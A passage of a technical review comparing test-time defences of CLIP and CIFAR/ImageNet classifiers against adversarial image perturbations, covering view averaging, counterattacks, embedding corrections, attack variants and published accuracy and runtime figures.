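Kim and Um provide further evidence that geometry matters most. Their defence, MAC, corrects several views of an image with counterattacks and averages the results. Its views combine a small random rotation, shift and rescaling with occasional blur, noise and colour changes. Robust accuracy falls from 45.2% to 44.9% without the colour changes, 44.7% without the noise, 42.3% without the blur and 6.0% without the geometric part. The last drop overstates the effect of geometry on the averaging alone, because MAC also uses the same random transformations to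 set how strongly it corrects each view. Without them, it may fail to detect the perturbation.

### Two mild views or 127

Using more views than TTE's nine can preserve much more accuracy under attack. Kim and Um also tested MTA, which gathers up to 127 augmented views per image. It combines their embeddings by mean shift, which moves an average towards the densest cluster of points, so an outlying view counts for less than it would in a plain mean. Under PGD-100 at 4/255, again computed on undefended CLIP, MTA kept 25.8% accuracy over ten datasets, while CLIP alone kept 0.0%. MTA's accuracy again varied widely, from 69.1% on Caltech-101 to 2.4% on aircraft models and 0.4% on EuroSAT.

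Xing and colleagues also tested nine of those ten datasets at 4/255. On these nine, MTA averages 25.0% and TTE 6.4%. The two groups used different attack lengths and somewhat different test sets, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but MTA is ahead on all nine. MTA helps more with the larger ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, keeping 39.9% over eight datasets, compared with 25.2% for the smaller ViT-B/32 on the same eight. However, MTA is much slower than plain CLIP, taking 6.68 seconds per image in Kim and Um's measurements, compared with 0.06.

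Yet Kim and Um also write that simply aggregating several views, without a counterattack, "offers little benefit". This seems to conflict with the 25.8% in their own results table, but the views involved explain the difference. Their statement comes from an ablation of MAC, which by default uses only two views: the attacked image and one augmented copy. The copy is rotated by at most 5°, shifted by at most 4% of the image's width or height (about nine pixels at CLIP's resolution) and rescaled by at most 8%. Blur, noise and colour changes each have a 50% chance of being added.

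Averaging over more views can correct an error on the original image, the only view the attacker optimised against, because the original then counts for less of the average. With two views, it makes up half. Suppose the perturbation leaves the true class 0.10 behind the highest-scoring wrong class in cosine similarity on the original, while the true class leads that same class by 0.02 on every other view. Averaging the original with one other view gives a mean lead of −0.04, so the prediction is wrong, whereas averaging it with nine others gives +0.008, so the prediction is correct.

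Adding views helps only if the added views are mostly right, because averaging can't remove an error they share. Kim and Um saw little improvement in MAC beyond two views, which they attribute to redundant or conflicting information. Their experiment included counterattacks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, but copies that differ by a few pixels are likely to be redundant.

A view's strength in this sense has little to do with how different it looks. A mirrored image looks much like the original, although the flip moves nearly every pixel value. In Liu and colleagues' method, averaging predictions over a pair of views that includes a mirrored one, after the correction, raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 39.18% to 48.01% and left clean accuracy unchanged. A pair of views can evidently help considerably when one of them displaces the perturbation and an earlier correction has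 already weakened it.

### Detecting an attack by disagreement

If a perturbation works on one view but fails on others, a defender might detect it by looking for disagreement between the predictions. Cohen and Giryes describe earlier detectors built on this idea. Some compare the class probabilities from two augmented views using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Another collects statistics over many views and can sometimes recover the right label, but its thresholds need tuning for each dataset. Cohen and Giryes instead train a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on the logits from many views of clean images and of images attacked in ten ways. The forest predicts the class from the pattern of outputs, rather than from their mean or a single threshold.

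For CLIP, two measurements seem at first to contradict each other. Xing and colleagues add noise $n$, drawn uniformly between $-r$ and $r$ for every pixel value, and measure how far the image embedding $f$ moves relative to its length:

$$\tau(x) = \frac{\|f(x+n) - f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}.$$

Xing and colleagues averaged the shift caused by noise over 100 random images from each of the 16 datasets, before and after a PGD attack at 1/255. The attacked images moved unusually little with noise of 1/255 or 4/255, but disproportionately far with stronger noise. The shift of clean images grew steadily as the noise increased. They call the attacked images' small shift under weak noise "false stability" and describe the image as trapped in a "toxic surrounding".

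Their explanation is that PGD has already pushed the image along the direction to which the encoder responds most strongly, and random noise has only a tiny component in that direction. This is incomplete, because random noise has a tiny component in any single direction, for clean images as much as for attacked ones. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels, the expected squared shift for small noise is

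$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Jn\|^2 = \frac{r^2}{3}\,\|J\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. For small noise, false stability means that the encoder is less sensitive overall at the attacked image. An argument about one direction doesn't establish this, though the measurements may still be correct. The effect may also depend on the model. Xing and colleagues cite earlier work by Wu and colleagues, on adversarially trained networks, which found attacked images more vulnerable to small noise than clean ones.

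Kim and Um use nearly the same ratio but replace the noise with a random augmentation $T$:

$$d(x) = \frac{\|f(T(x)) - f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}.$$

On all 20 datasets, the mean of $d$ rises steadily as the attacker's budget grows. The noise-based measure has no consistent trend. On ImageNet-S, a collection of sketches, it rises between budgets of 1/255 and 4/255 and then falls at 8/255.

The two findings are compatible if a transformation's effect depends on whether it disrupts the perturbation. Small noise leaves the perturbation effective, so the embedding stays near the wrong class. A rotation or shift misaligns the perturbation with the pixel grid, so the embedding can move back towards that of the clean image. A stronger attack pushes the embedding further away, so it has further to return. Very strong noise may also disrupt the perturbation, which would explain the sudden movement in Xing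 and colleagues' test. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

Disagreement between an image and a rotated or shifted copy is a sign of attack. With slightly noisy copies, a detector should instead flag images that agree too closely, because flagging disagreement would tend to pick out the clean ones. Accordingly, TTC corrects an image when noise of up to 4/255 moves its embedding by less than 20% of its length. MAC applies most of its correction when an augmentation moves the embedding by more than about 70%.

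TTC's threshold separates clean images from attacked ones imperfectly. On ImageNet, clean accuracy is 59.34% with random noise alone and 49.39% with TTC, so TTC must be wrongly correcting many clean images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is 81.18% in both cases, which suggests that TTC leaves clean images alone there. But raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 increases robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 28.75% to 52.36%, so the lower threshold must miss many attacked images. Across all 16 datasets, the same change in threshold raises robust accuracy by 5.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 12 points.

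Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FPT-Noise*, likewise find that the small-noise measure separates clean and attacked images poorly, especially on fine-grained datasets. They measure the shift at two noise levels, 4/255 and 32/255, and subtract the shift under the weaker noise from the shift under the stronger. Their test treats a large difference as evidence of an attack because, as Xing and colleagues observed, attacked images shift little under weak noise and a lot under strong noise.

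When Kim and Um replaced the augmentation-based measure in MAC with the noise-based one, robust accuracy fell by 37.7 points on average. MAC lowers clean accuracy by only 0.2 points on the ten main datasets, so false alarms seem to do little harm. Still, their curves average over many images and can rise steadily even when the values for individual clean and attacked images overlap. The signal also depends on the perturbation failing on other views, so an attacker who makes the perturbation survive a shift or a change of size should reduce both the disagreement between views and the benefit of averaging.

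### Resizing the image during the attack

DI²-FGSM (DI²) does something close to this without using any information about the defence. It runs PGD, but at some steps it randomly shrinks the image and pads it back to full size before computing the gradient. It was designed to produce perturbations that also fool networks other than the one under attack. Varying the image makes the perturbation less likely to depend on one exact alignment of pixels.

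Kim and Um ran DI² with the same budget (4/255), step size and number of steps as PGD, so the resizing is the only substantial difference. The resizing was mild, with a resize rate of 0.9 and a probability of one half of being applied at each step. The table shows robust accuracy in percent over ten datasets. It includes R-TPT, which adjusts CLIP's text prompt for each image and weights the views by reliability.

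| Method | PGD-100 | DI² | AutoAttack | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| TTC | 6.8 | 5.1 | 8.4 | 42.3 |
| MTA | 25.8 | 14.5 | 32.5 | 31.7 |
| R-TPT | 37.5 | 20.8 | 43.4 | 41.4 |
| MAC | 45.2 | 21.3 | 47.4 | 47.5 |

MTA and R-TPT lose about 44% of their robust accuracy when the attacker switches from PGD to DI², and MAC loses 53%. Undefended CLIP has zero robust accuracy under both attacks, so the difference between the attacks shows only when the defence uses other views or corrects the image.

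AutoAttack is the standard stringent test for a single model, but MTA, R-TPT and MAC all do better against it than against PGD-100. A plausible reason is that AutoAttack is designed to find any wrong answer for each image, whereas PGD keeps increasing the loss after the prediction has changed. Other views can more easily undo a perturbation that has only just crossed the decision boundary. The CW attack fits this explanation, since Kim and Um's version searches for a small perturbation and accepts any lead for a wrong class, however slight. That version limits the Euclidean size of the change and runs for 500 steps, so its results aren't comparable with the ten-step CW figures for TTE.

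DI² is still a weak test of these defences. On average, half of its steps use the untransformed image, and it never computes the averaged prediction or the correction the defender applies. Even so, MAC's lead over MTA shrinks from 19.4 points to 6.8, and its lead over R-TPT from 7.7 to 0.5.

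## CLIP defences that weight views or correct the image

A plain mean gives the attacked image as much weight as any other view, although the attacker optimised the perturbation for that image. Most CLIP defences proposed in 2025 and 2026 try to improve on this. Some give less weight to views that look unreliable. Others change the image or its embedding to undo part of the perturbation, and use other views to guide the correction or average its results. The attacks below are all non-adaptive.

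### Weighting the views

R-TPT, short for robust test-time prompt tuning, modifies an older method called TPT, whose purpose was to make CLIP more accurate on clean images. CLIP's prompt "a photo of a" enters the text encoder as four vectors. TPT treats these vectors as adjustable and tunes them afresh for each test image. It makes 64 augmented views, keeps those with the most confident predictions, averages their class probabilities and takes a gradient step that lowers the entropy of the average. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is:

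$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c .$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability.

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, split TPT's objective into two parts. If $p^b$ is the prediction on view $b$ and $\bar p$ is the mean over $B$ views, then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left[H(p^b) + \mathrm{KL}(p^b \,\|\, \bar p)\right].$$

Lowering $H(p^b)$ makes each view's prediction more confident, while lowering the Kullback–Leibler term pulls every prediction towards the mean. On a clean image the views nearly agree, so this term has little effect. An attacked image often produces a confident wrong prediction, which survives the selection and distorts the mean. Suppose the original gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 and a crop gives "cat" 0.7. The mean favours "dog" by 0.645 to 0.355, so lowering its entropy pushes the crop's prediction towards "dog" as well. Lowering the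 two entropies separately instead raises the crop's probability for "cat". R-TPT therefore drops the Kullback–Leibler term and takes one step to lower the average of the separate entropies.

It then weights the views by how closely they resemble one another. For the embedding $f_i$ of each view, R-TPT finds the set $N_i$ of its $K$ nearest neighbours among the other views and computes

$$r_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k \in N_i} \cos(f_i, f_k).$$

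A softmax over these reliabilities gives the weights for the final average. If most crops of a cat lie close together and the attacked original lies apart from them, the original gets little weight. Sheng and colleagues plot weights close to zero for attacked images. The implementation presumably scales up the cosine similarities before the softmax, because with raw values a view with a similarity of 0.5 would still get about two-thirds of the weight of a view with 0.9. The rule assumes that the undamaged views form the tightest cluster, but Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, object that misclassified views can form tight clusters too.

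Sheng and colleagues ran an ablation to measure how much each part contributes, using the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, eight datasets and seven steps of PGD at 1/255. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Averaging over views | Similarity weights | Prompt tuning | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 53.2 | 2.4 |
| No | No | Yes | 55.2 | 3.6 |
| Yes | No | No | 50.6 | 41.3 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 53.3 | 44.3 |
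| Yes | Yes | No | 51.6 | 44.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 53.7 | 45.8 |

Plain averaging accounts for 38.9 of the 43.4 points of robust accuracy gained. The weights and the tuning together add the other 4.5 points. They also reverse the 2.6-point drop in clean accuracy that plain averaging causes. No row combines averaging with TPT's original objective, so the ablation doesn't show how much R-TPT gains from dropping the Kullback–Leibler term.

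The results on aircraft pictures, one of the eight datasets, look wrong. Every method, including undefended CLIP, has a robust accuracy exactly equal to its clean accuracy, which suggests that the attack was never applied to those images. On the other seven datasets, plain averaging reaches 44.8% robust accuracy and R-TPT reaches 49.9%. With a different version of CLIP (ViT-B/16) and PGD-100 at 4/255, plain averaging reaches 35.2% on the same seven datasets and R-TPT reaches 43.7%. The refinements may matter more when the perturbation is larger, although the change of model could also explain the wider gap. MTA reaches 30.7% in this second test, so discounting outliers evidently isn't enough to beat a plain mean under attack, though MTA keeps more clean accuracy.

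The number of views seems to matter less than their type. On UCF101, a set of frames from videos of human actions, cutting R-TPT from 64 views to 16 lowered its robust accuracy from 41.0% to 40.0%. TTE's nine flips and fixed crops did far worse at 4/255 in Xing and colleagues' tests, and seven more views of the same type probably would not have made up the difference.

### Correcting the image first

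TTC, the counterattack method of Xing and colleagues, applies the attacker's own tool to the received image. It searches for a small change $\delta$ that moves the image's embedding as far as possible from where it is now:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_d} \; \| f(x+\delta) - f(x) \| .$$

The defender's budget $\varepsilon_d$ is 4/255, and the search needs no label. The distance is zero at $\delta = 0$ and gives no useful search direction there, so TTC starts from random noise. It also uses this noise for the 20% test described earlier. If the image passes as clean, TTC stops. Otherwise it runs two steps of PGD and combines the starting noise with the result of each step, using weights that grow exponentially. At the default setting, these weights are about 2%, 12% and 87%. CLIP then classifies the changed image.

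TTC aims to leave the "toxic surrounding" described earlier. Its objective does not favour the correct class over any other, as Su and Balogh point out, but it still does much better than two earlier methods that refer to the classes. Anti-adversary moves the image towards the class that CLIP currently ranks first, which is usually wrong after an attack. Hedge Defense increases the cross-entropy loss for all classes at once. Under PGD-10 at 1/255, averaged over 16 datasets, Xing and colleagues report 12.01% for Anti-adversary, 13.81% for Hedge Defense and 39.17% for TTC, all with the same correction budget.

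The right number of steps depends on the attack's strength. At 1/255, fewer than three steps are enough on most datasets, and further steps start to damage the image. At 4/255, Xing and colleagues used five steps and reached 20.63%. A defender who doesn't know the attack's strength has to guess, and Xing and colleagues recommend no more than three steps.

TTC also adds little to some adversarially trained models. At 1/255 it raises TeCoA's robust accuracy only from 26.54% to 29.06%, though it raises that of FARE, which is fine-tuned without labels, from 20.00% to 33.85%. Xing and colleagues explain that a counterattack works only if small pixel changes can move the embedding a long way, which adversarial training is meant to prevent. R-TPT doesn't depend on this sensitivity, but its gain also shrinks on TeCoA. It raises robust accuracy at 4/255 from 13.1% to 21.7%, while plain averaging over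 the views already achieves 19.8%.

### One shared correction

Liu and colleagues' method, SCC, adds other views of the image and a provisional label to this counterattack. They had found that TTC's correction often moves an image towards a wrong class that resembles the right one, and that the result varies from view to view.

SCC begins with a warm-up, which is a short run of TTC on the received image. It makes two views of the warmed-up image, one of them mirrored and both with random noise, and averages their logits. A softmax with a temperature of 0.5, which exaggerates the differences between classes, turns the average into probabilities $p_k$. The most probable class $\hat y$ becomes the provisional label, or pseudo-label. SCC also blends the text embeddings $t_k$ of all classes in proportion to their probabilities:

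$$t_{\text{soft}} = \sum_k p_k t_k .$$

SCC then returns to the received image and searches for a new correction within 4/255. The search maximises

$$4\left[\cos\big(f(x+\delta), t_{\text{soft}}\big) - \max_{k \ne \hat y} \cos\big(f(x+\delta), t_k\big)\right] + \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|^2 .$$

The bracket pulls the image towards the blended description and away from the strongest rival class. The last term pushes it away from the received embedding, as in TTC. SCC then makes two views of the corrected image in the same way and averages their logits. Both views share one correction, because SCC computes it before making them. The earlier inequalities concern this average of logits.

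Liu and colleagues test their defence with and without each of its two components at 1/255 over 16 datasets. With neither, robust accuracy is 39.18%, about the same as TTC's. The pseudo-label and its objective (semantic consistency) raise it to 39.76%, averaging over views (spatial consistency) raises it to 48.01%, and both together raise it to 51.68%. The pseudo-label therefore adds 0.6 points on its own and 3.7 when combined with averaging, while averaging adds at least 8.8.

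Better pseudo-labels wouldn't help much on average. When Liu and colleagues guided SCC with CLIP's predictions on the clean images, which a real defender doesn't have, average robust accuracy rose only to 53.62%. It rose from 65.39% to 81.57% on photographs of food but fell from 59.18% to 48.63% on CIFAR-10.

The gain from adding views in SCC levels off after two to four, probably because every view is either mirrored or not. A third view therefore repeats one of these two arrangements with new noise, and noise alone does little to disrupt an adversarial perturbation.

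Liu and colleagues say their evaluation includes "adaptive attacks", but the attacker in these tests has no access to the test-time operations. With the attack budget raised to 4/255, SCC keeps 27.88% accuracy and TTC keeps 20.63%.

### One correction for each view

MAC, by Kim and Um, reverses the order. It makes its two views first and computes a separate correction for each. Each correction $\delta_i$ maximises TTC's distance for its own view, in four steps and within a budget of 8/255. The augmentation test described earlier, applied to each view, then gives a shift $d_i$ that sets the strength of the correction:

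$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d_i-0.7)/0.01}}, \qquad v_i' = v_i + w_i\,\delta_i .$$

MAC averages the class similarities of the corrected views $v_i'$. The weighting is nearly all-or-nothing, although it is meant to be gradual. The weight rises from 0.12 at a shift of 0.68 to 0.88 at a shift of 0.72.

Kim and Um's objective adds up one squared distance per view, and each distance depends only on that view's own correction. Maximising the sum is therefore the same as running TTC on each view separately, although they describe the counterattack as guiding the views jointly. The views affect one another only in the final average. Going from one view to several raised robust accuracy by nearly five points. This gain must come from the averaging and from starting one of the corrections at an image whose perturbation the augmentation has already disturbed.

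In the earlier PGD-100 comparison at 4/255 over ten datasets, MAC leads with 45.2% to R-TPT's 37.5%. On ImageNet and four variants of it, such as sketches and artistic renditions, MAC averages 38.3% and R-TPT 30.5%. Part of this lead comes from MAC's larger correction budget. With TTC's budget of 4/255, MAC falls to 33.7% on the ten datasets, below R-TPT. A defender can use a larger budget because nobody needs to look at the corrected image, but TTC drops from 6.8% to 3.9% when its budget is raised to 8/255.

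### Why TTC scores 20.63% in one paper and 6.8% in another

Both figures are for attacks at 4/255 on the same version of CLIP (ViT-B/32), but they average over different datasets. Xing and colleagues' 16 include STL-10, where TTC keeps 52.40%, and PCAM, where it keeps 47.39%. Kim and Um's main ten include neither. On the nine datasets that appear in both averages, the results that Liu and colleagues list for Xing and colleagues' set-up average 16.7%, while Kim and Um's average 6.8%. The choice of datasets thus accounts for about four points of the difference, leaving about ten.

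The attacks and the settings of TTC also differ. Xing and colleagues attacked with ten steps of PGD and raised the number of counterattack steps from two to five for this budget. Kim and Um attacked with 100 steps and ran TTC at its default settings, which probably means two counterattack steps, since their clean accuracies for TTC are closer to the earlier two-step results. On pictures of pets they report 81.9%, compared with 83.35% for two steps and 64.70% for five in the earlier work. On ImageNet they report 51.8%, compared with 49.39% for two steps and 34.00% for five. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the longer attack from the effect of using fewer counterattack steps.

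Kim and Um also tested MAC on five other datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10, Caltech-256 and Country211) under PGD-10 and compared it with TTC's published five-step results. MAC leads by 12.9 points on these datasets, compared with 38.4 on the earlier ones. The tests of SCC used the same five datasets, as did Su and Balogh, who also ran R-TPT. The table averages the published results, in percent, for PGD-10 at 4/255 on ViT-B/32.

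| Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.13 | 0.15 |
| TTE, nine views | 67.35 | 12.17 |
| TTC, five steps | 64.39 | 23.93 |
| SCC | 65.59 | 33.07 |
| R-TPT | 64.41 | 36.71 |
| MAC | 66.55 | 36.83 |
| ATAC | 64.31 | 86.56 |

These numbers come from separate experiments, so gaps of a point or two mean little. R-TPT and MAC score about the same here, although MAC led by 7.7 points in Kim and Um's main comparison. SCC scores a few points lower, with half of MAC's correction budget. ATAC's result is of a different kind and needs an explanation.

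### When attacked images are easier than clean ones

ATAC, Su and Balogh's method, classifies attacked images more accurately than clean ones, although Sheng and colleagues describe clean accuracy as the upper bound of a defence. Over 13 datasets, it classifies 80.94% of attacked images correctly but only 60.20% of clean ones. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, it is right on 65.55% of attacked images and 16.45% of clean ones.

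ATAC works on the embedding and needs no gradients. It makes five views of the received image, one mirrored and four rotated by 15° or 30° in either direction, and measures how the embedding moves from the original to each of them. On a clean image the five movements should point in different directions. On an attacked image they should all point away from the damage. If their average cosine similarity with the mean movement exceeds 0.85, ATAC shifts the embedding $f_x$ along it:

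$$f^* = f_x + 7\,(\bar f - f_x),$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean embedding of the five views. (Su and Balogh's printed formula has the opposite sign, which would move the embedding away from the views and contradict their description of a recovery direction.)

The factor 7 matters most. Suppose the perturbation has moved the clean embedding $f_0$ by $a$, and the views keep a share $b$ of that movement. Ignoring other effects of the rotations and the flip, $f_x = f_0 + a$ and $\bar f = f_0 + ba$, so

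$$f^* = f_0 + (7b-6)\,a .$$

If half of the attacker's shift remains in the views, the corrected embedding is $f_0 - 2.5a$, so ATAC has reversed the shift and made it 2.5 times as large. Plain averaging can't do this, because an average lies between the embeddings that go into it.

The attacker used the true label to compute $a$, which moves the image away from the correct class. The reverse of $a$ therefore points towards the correct class, and can move the embedding there even when CLIP would have misclassified the clean photograph. Su and Balogh acknowledge that ATAC exploits a "fundamental flaw" of untargeted gradient attacks, which are designed to cause any wrong answer rather than a particular one. They report that ATAC still outperforms other defences when the attack lacks this flaw. The 80.94% therefore reflects this type of attack as much as it reflects ATAC, and doesn't show that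 CLIP with ATAC could recognise four out of five attacked images without information from the true label.

Some of the other methods probably benefit from the same clue. On PCAM, which has two classes, undefended CLIP is right on 0.08% of images attacked at 1/255, so reversing its answers would make it right on 99.92%. SCC classifies 69.99% of the attacked PCAM images correctly but only 54.41% of the clean ones. When Liu and colleagues replaced SCC's pseudo-labels with predictions on the clean images, accuracy under attack fell to 47.54%, so the original pseudo-labels must have contained information that CLIP didn't get from the clean images. MAC, on the larger ViT-L/14, scores 31.3% on attacked aircraft and 28.0% on clean ones. A clue left by the attacker is at least as likely an explanation for this as the exceptional recovery Kim and Um suggest.

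Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, also move the embedding past an average of views, but they adjust the correction to each image. They start from the problem that Xing and colleagues met with the number of steps, namely that a correction strong enough for a large perturbation damages a clean or lightly perturbed image. ReACT-CLIP adds weak noise and then strong noise to the image, measures how far the embedding moves each time, and computes the relative increase:

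$$r = \frac{d_{\text{high}} - d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}} .$$

Because of the false stability described earlier, $r$ grows with the strength of the attack. ReACT-CLIP then averages the embeddings of several noisy copies, with noise of scale $0.03 + 0.042\,r$ (0.072 at $r = 1$ and 0.24 at $r = 5$), and moves the original embedding towards this average and beyond it.

ReACT-CLIP uses noise to set the strength of the correction, but it decides whether to correct at all with a separate test. Clean and lightly attacked images have similar values of $r$, so ReACT-CLIP also compares CLIP's class probabilities on the image and on a slightly shifted or otherwise spatially altered copy. It measures their disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and corrects the image only if the sum of $r$ and the disagreement exceeds a threshold.

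Malik and colleagues report about 60% accuracy under PGD-10 over 12 datasets at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255, while the accuracy of the other defences they tested falls steeply over that range. They had fitted the noise formula to PGD-10 attacks on Caltech-256 at four budgets in this range, so the evaluation partly repeats the calibration conditions. The flat curve also fits the explanation of ATAC's results, that when an attacker ignores the defence, a larger perturbation is more damaging but also easier to recognise and reverse.

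### Satellite images, aircraft and medical scans

Low robust accuracy can mean that the defence failed or that CLIP classifies even the clean images poorly. For example, MAC's accuracy on attacked aircraft images is only 15.5%, but clean accuracy on that dataset is 18.2%, so MAC preserves 85% of it. On the satellite images of EuroSAT, MAC preserves 39% of clean accuracy (11.4% out of 29.4%). On each of the other nine datasets in that test, it preserves at least 65%.

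Several other defences also do poorly on EuroSAT. SCC is well ahead of TTC there at 1/255, but at 4/255 its accuracy is 10.61%, below TTC's 13.57%. The order also reverses on the tissue samples of PCAM, with 44.19% for SCC and 47.39% for TTC. The additional views seem to lead to wrong predictions in SCC when the perturbation is large and the images are unlike ordinary photographs.

Augmentation can damage these images even without an attack. In Sheng and colleagues' tests with ViT-B/16, averaging over 64 views lowered clean accuracy on EuroSAT from 42.2% to 28.2%, and R-TPT brought it back only to 34.7%. Su and Balogh, using ViT-B/32, found that R-TPT lowered it from 42.59% to 21.83%. Random noise instead raises CLIP's clean accuracy on the same images from 42.59% to 53.24%, so a transformation that helps on one type of image may not help on another. Kim and Um name medical and satellite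 images as a limitation of MAC, since the transformations that preserve the meaning of a photograph may not suit them.

Liu and colleagues tested SCC on six sets of medical images at 1/255. With ordinary CLIP, robust accuracy rises from 0.02% to 7.38% with TTC and 13.32% with SCC, but clean accuracy is only 22.33%. BioMedCLIP, a version trained on biomedical images and text, has a clean accuracy of 44.90%. Its robust accuracy is 0.08% without a defence, 10.62% with TTC and 34.00% with SCC. SCC's robust accuracy with this model ranges from 16.56% on tissue from colorectal tumours to 57.58% on chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients and others. The X-rays gave the best result even though SCC's mirrored view puts the heart on the wrong side. Mirroring may have contributed to the fall in their clean accuracy from 72.53% to 68.95%.

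With ordinary CLIP on the same X-rays, SCC scores 7.30% and TTC 7.51%. Clean accuracy is only 6.39%, so the defences had almost no accuracy to recover. The quality of the underlying model limits these defences at least as much as the choice of views does.

### Clean accuracy and running time

Most of the corrections lower clean accuracy by one or two points on average. Over 16 datasets, CLIP's 61.51% falls to 60.21% with SCC and 59.75% with two-step TTC. Five-step TTC lowers it further, to 55.99%, and most of that loss falls on a few datasets, with ImageNet dropping by 25.7 points and pets by 22.7. SCC avoids this at 4/255 and keeps 60.42%. MAC loses 0.2 points on its ten datasets, and ATAC loses 2.4 on its 13. These averages don't show failures on individual datasets, like R-TPT's on EuroSAT, so a user would need to check clean accuracy on the type of image they plan to classify.

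Running times differ much more. Kim and Um measured time and memory per image on one A100 processor, using batches where the method allowed.

| Method | Seconds per image | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| TTC | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| MAC | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| MTA | 6.68 | 0.23 |
| R-TPT | 6.73 | 1.89 |

R-TPT is slow because it tunes a prompt for every image. This prevents batching images and requires storing gradients and optimiser state. Its running time depends heavily on the set-up. Sheng and colleagues report 0.58 seconds with 64 views and 0.20 seconds with 16, while Liu and colleagues report 0.37 seconds and Su and Balogh report 0.92 seconds. R-TPT takes about 31 times as long as TTC in Liu and colleagues' measurements, 44 times as long in Su and Balogh's, and 84 times as long in Kim and Um's.

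ATAC needs only forward passes through the image encoder and takes 0.018 seconds, slightly less than TTC's 0.021 on the same machine. Liu and colleagues report 0.0125 seconds for SCC and 0.012 for TTC. This difference looks too small, because SCC runs five warm-up steps before a correction as long as TTC's. Either something other than the counterattack takes up most of the time in both measurements, or the SCC figure leaves out the warm-up.

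## Attacks computed through a fixed set of averaged views

In the CLIP experiments above, the attacker did not take the defence into account. When the set of views is fixed, an attacker can easily do so by following the exact gradient of the averaged prediction. Any robustness that remains against this attack must come from the averaging itself. Pérez and colleagues tested their wrapper, TTE, this way in 2021.

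### How TTE works

TTE takes a trained classifier and a list of transformations. It applies each transformation to the image and always includes the untransformed image as one of the views. It then passes all the views through the classifier as one batch and returns the mean of the scores. The classifier needs no retraining, and the code is fewer than 30 lines long.

The transformations are mirror flips, crops and mirrored crops. To crop a CIFAR image, TTE pads it with four pixels of zeros on each side and cuts out a window of the original size, which shifts the picture by up to four pixels in each direction. TTE chooses the crop positions at random once, at set-up, and uses them for every image. Gradients pass through these operations, so an attack that works on the classifier alone runs unmodified on the classifier with TTE.

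### Results under AutoAttack

Pérez and colleagues wrapped seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models in TTE and ran AutoAttack on the wrapped models at 8/255. The models, all from 2021 or earlier, refine adversarial training in different ways. For example, TRADES adds a loss term that controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, HYDRA prunes the network, and IN-Pret starts from weights trained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent and the gain in points.

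| Model | Clean, one view | Clean, averaged | Robust, one view | Robust, averaged | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATES | 86.84 | 86.86 | 51.46 | 54.17 | 2.71 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 85.14 | 53.11 | 55.49 | 2.38 |
| IN-Pret | 87.11 | 87.13 | 54.92 | 56.43 | 1.51 |
| MART | 87.50 | 87.79 | 56.75 | 58.94 | 2.19 |
| HYDRA | 88.98 | 88.82 | 57.64 | 60.38 | 2.74 |
| AWP | 88.25 | 88.07 | 60.53 | 61.99 | 1.46 |
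| Gowal et al. | 89.48 | 89.41 | 63.29 | 64.55 | 1.26 |

Robust accuracy rises by 2.04 points on average, while clean accuracy hardly changes. On CIFAR-100, Pérez and colleagues report an average gain of 1.29 points for three models, but that figure includes an error. They list a gain of 1.19 points for IN-Pret, whose accuracy rises from 28.61% to 29.50%, a gain of 0.89. Correcting this lowers the average to 1.19 points.

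The ImageNet test used Feature Denoising, an adversarially trained network with extra blocks that clean up its internal features. At 16/255, averaging raised its robust accuracy by about half, from 4.23% to 6.44%, but the attack still succeeded on more than nine images in ten.

A network without adversarial training gained the most. Pérez and colleagues attacked it at only 2/255, since the usual budgets reduce such a network's accuracy to about zero. Its robust accuracy rose from 16.18% to 29.81% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.72% to 1.68% on CIFAR-100.

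Much of the difference between the 13.63-point gain on the undefended CIFAR-10 network and the 2.04-point gain comes from how steeply accuracy falls as the budget grows. The undefended network loses 76.4 points between a budget of zero and 2/255, or about 38 points for each 1/255. At that rate, an attacker could cancel the gain with roughly 0.4/255 of extra budget. Pérez and colleagues also attacked a smaller network, trained with TRADES, at several budgets. Its single-view accuracy fell from 48.69% at 8/255 to 15.84% at 16/255, about 4 points for each 1/255. Averaging added 2.71 points at 8/255, which about 0.7/255 of extra budget would cancel. These conversions are rough because they assume a straight line between measured budgets, but in both cases the attacker needs less than one extra brightness level per pixel value to cancel the gain from averaging.

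The gain also tends to be smaller on more robust models. It averages 1.36 points on the two most robust models in the table and 2.31 on the other five. It may be smaller still on newer models, the best of which now has a robust accuracy of 75.28% on RobustBench. However, there seems to be no published AutoAttack test of fixed averaged views on the stronger models released since 2021. RobustBench's rules wouldn't exclude TTE, because it uses neither randomness nor an optimisation loop. In recent papers on CLIP, Deng and colleagues describe TTE's gains at 1/255 as limited, and Su and Balogh include it at 4/255, but in both cases the attacker ignores the views.

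### Is the gain real?

A defence can seem robust because it gives the attacker poor gradients. Pérez and colleagues looked for signs of this in the smaller TRADES network with ten views, using APGD-T, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that targets particular wrong classes. Increasing the attack from 5 to 50 steps lowered accuracy from 52.11% to 51.41%, and another 50 steps lowered it by only 0.01 percentage points more. Accuracy levelled off in the same way without averaging. At a perturbation size of 64/255, which can destroy most of the picture, the attack reduced the averaged model's accuracy to 0.01%, as it should if the gradients are useful.

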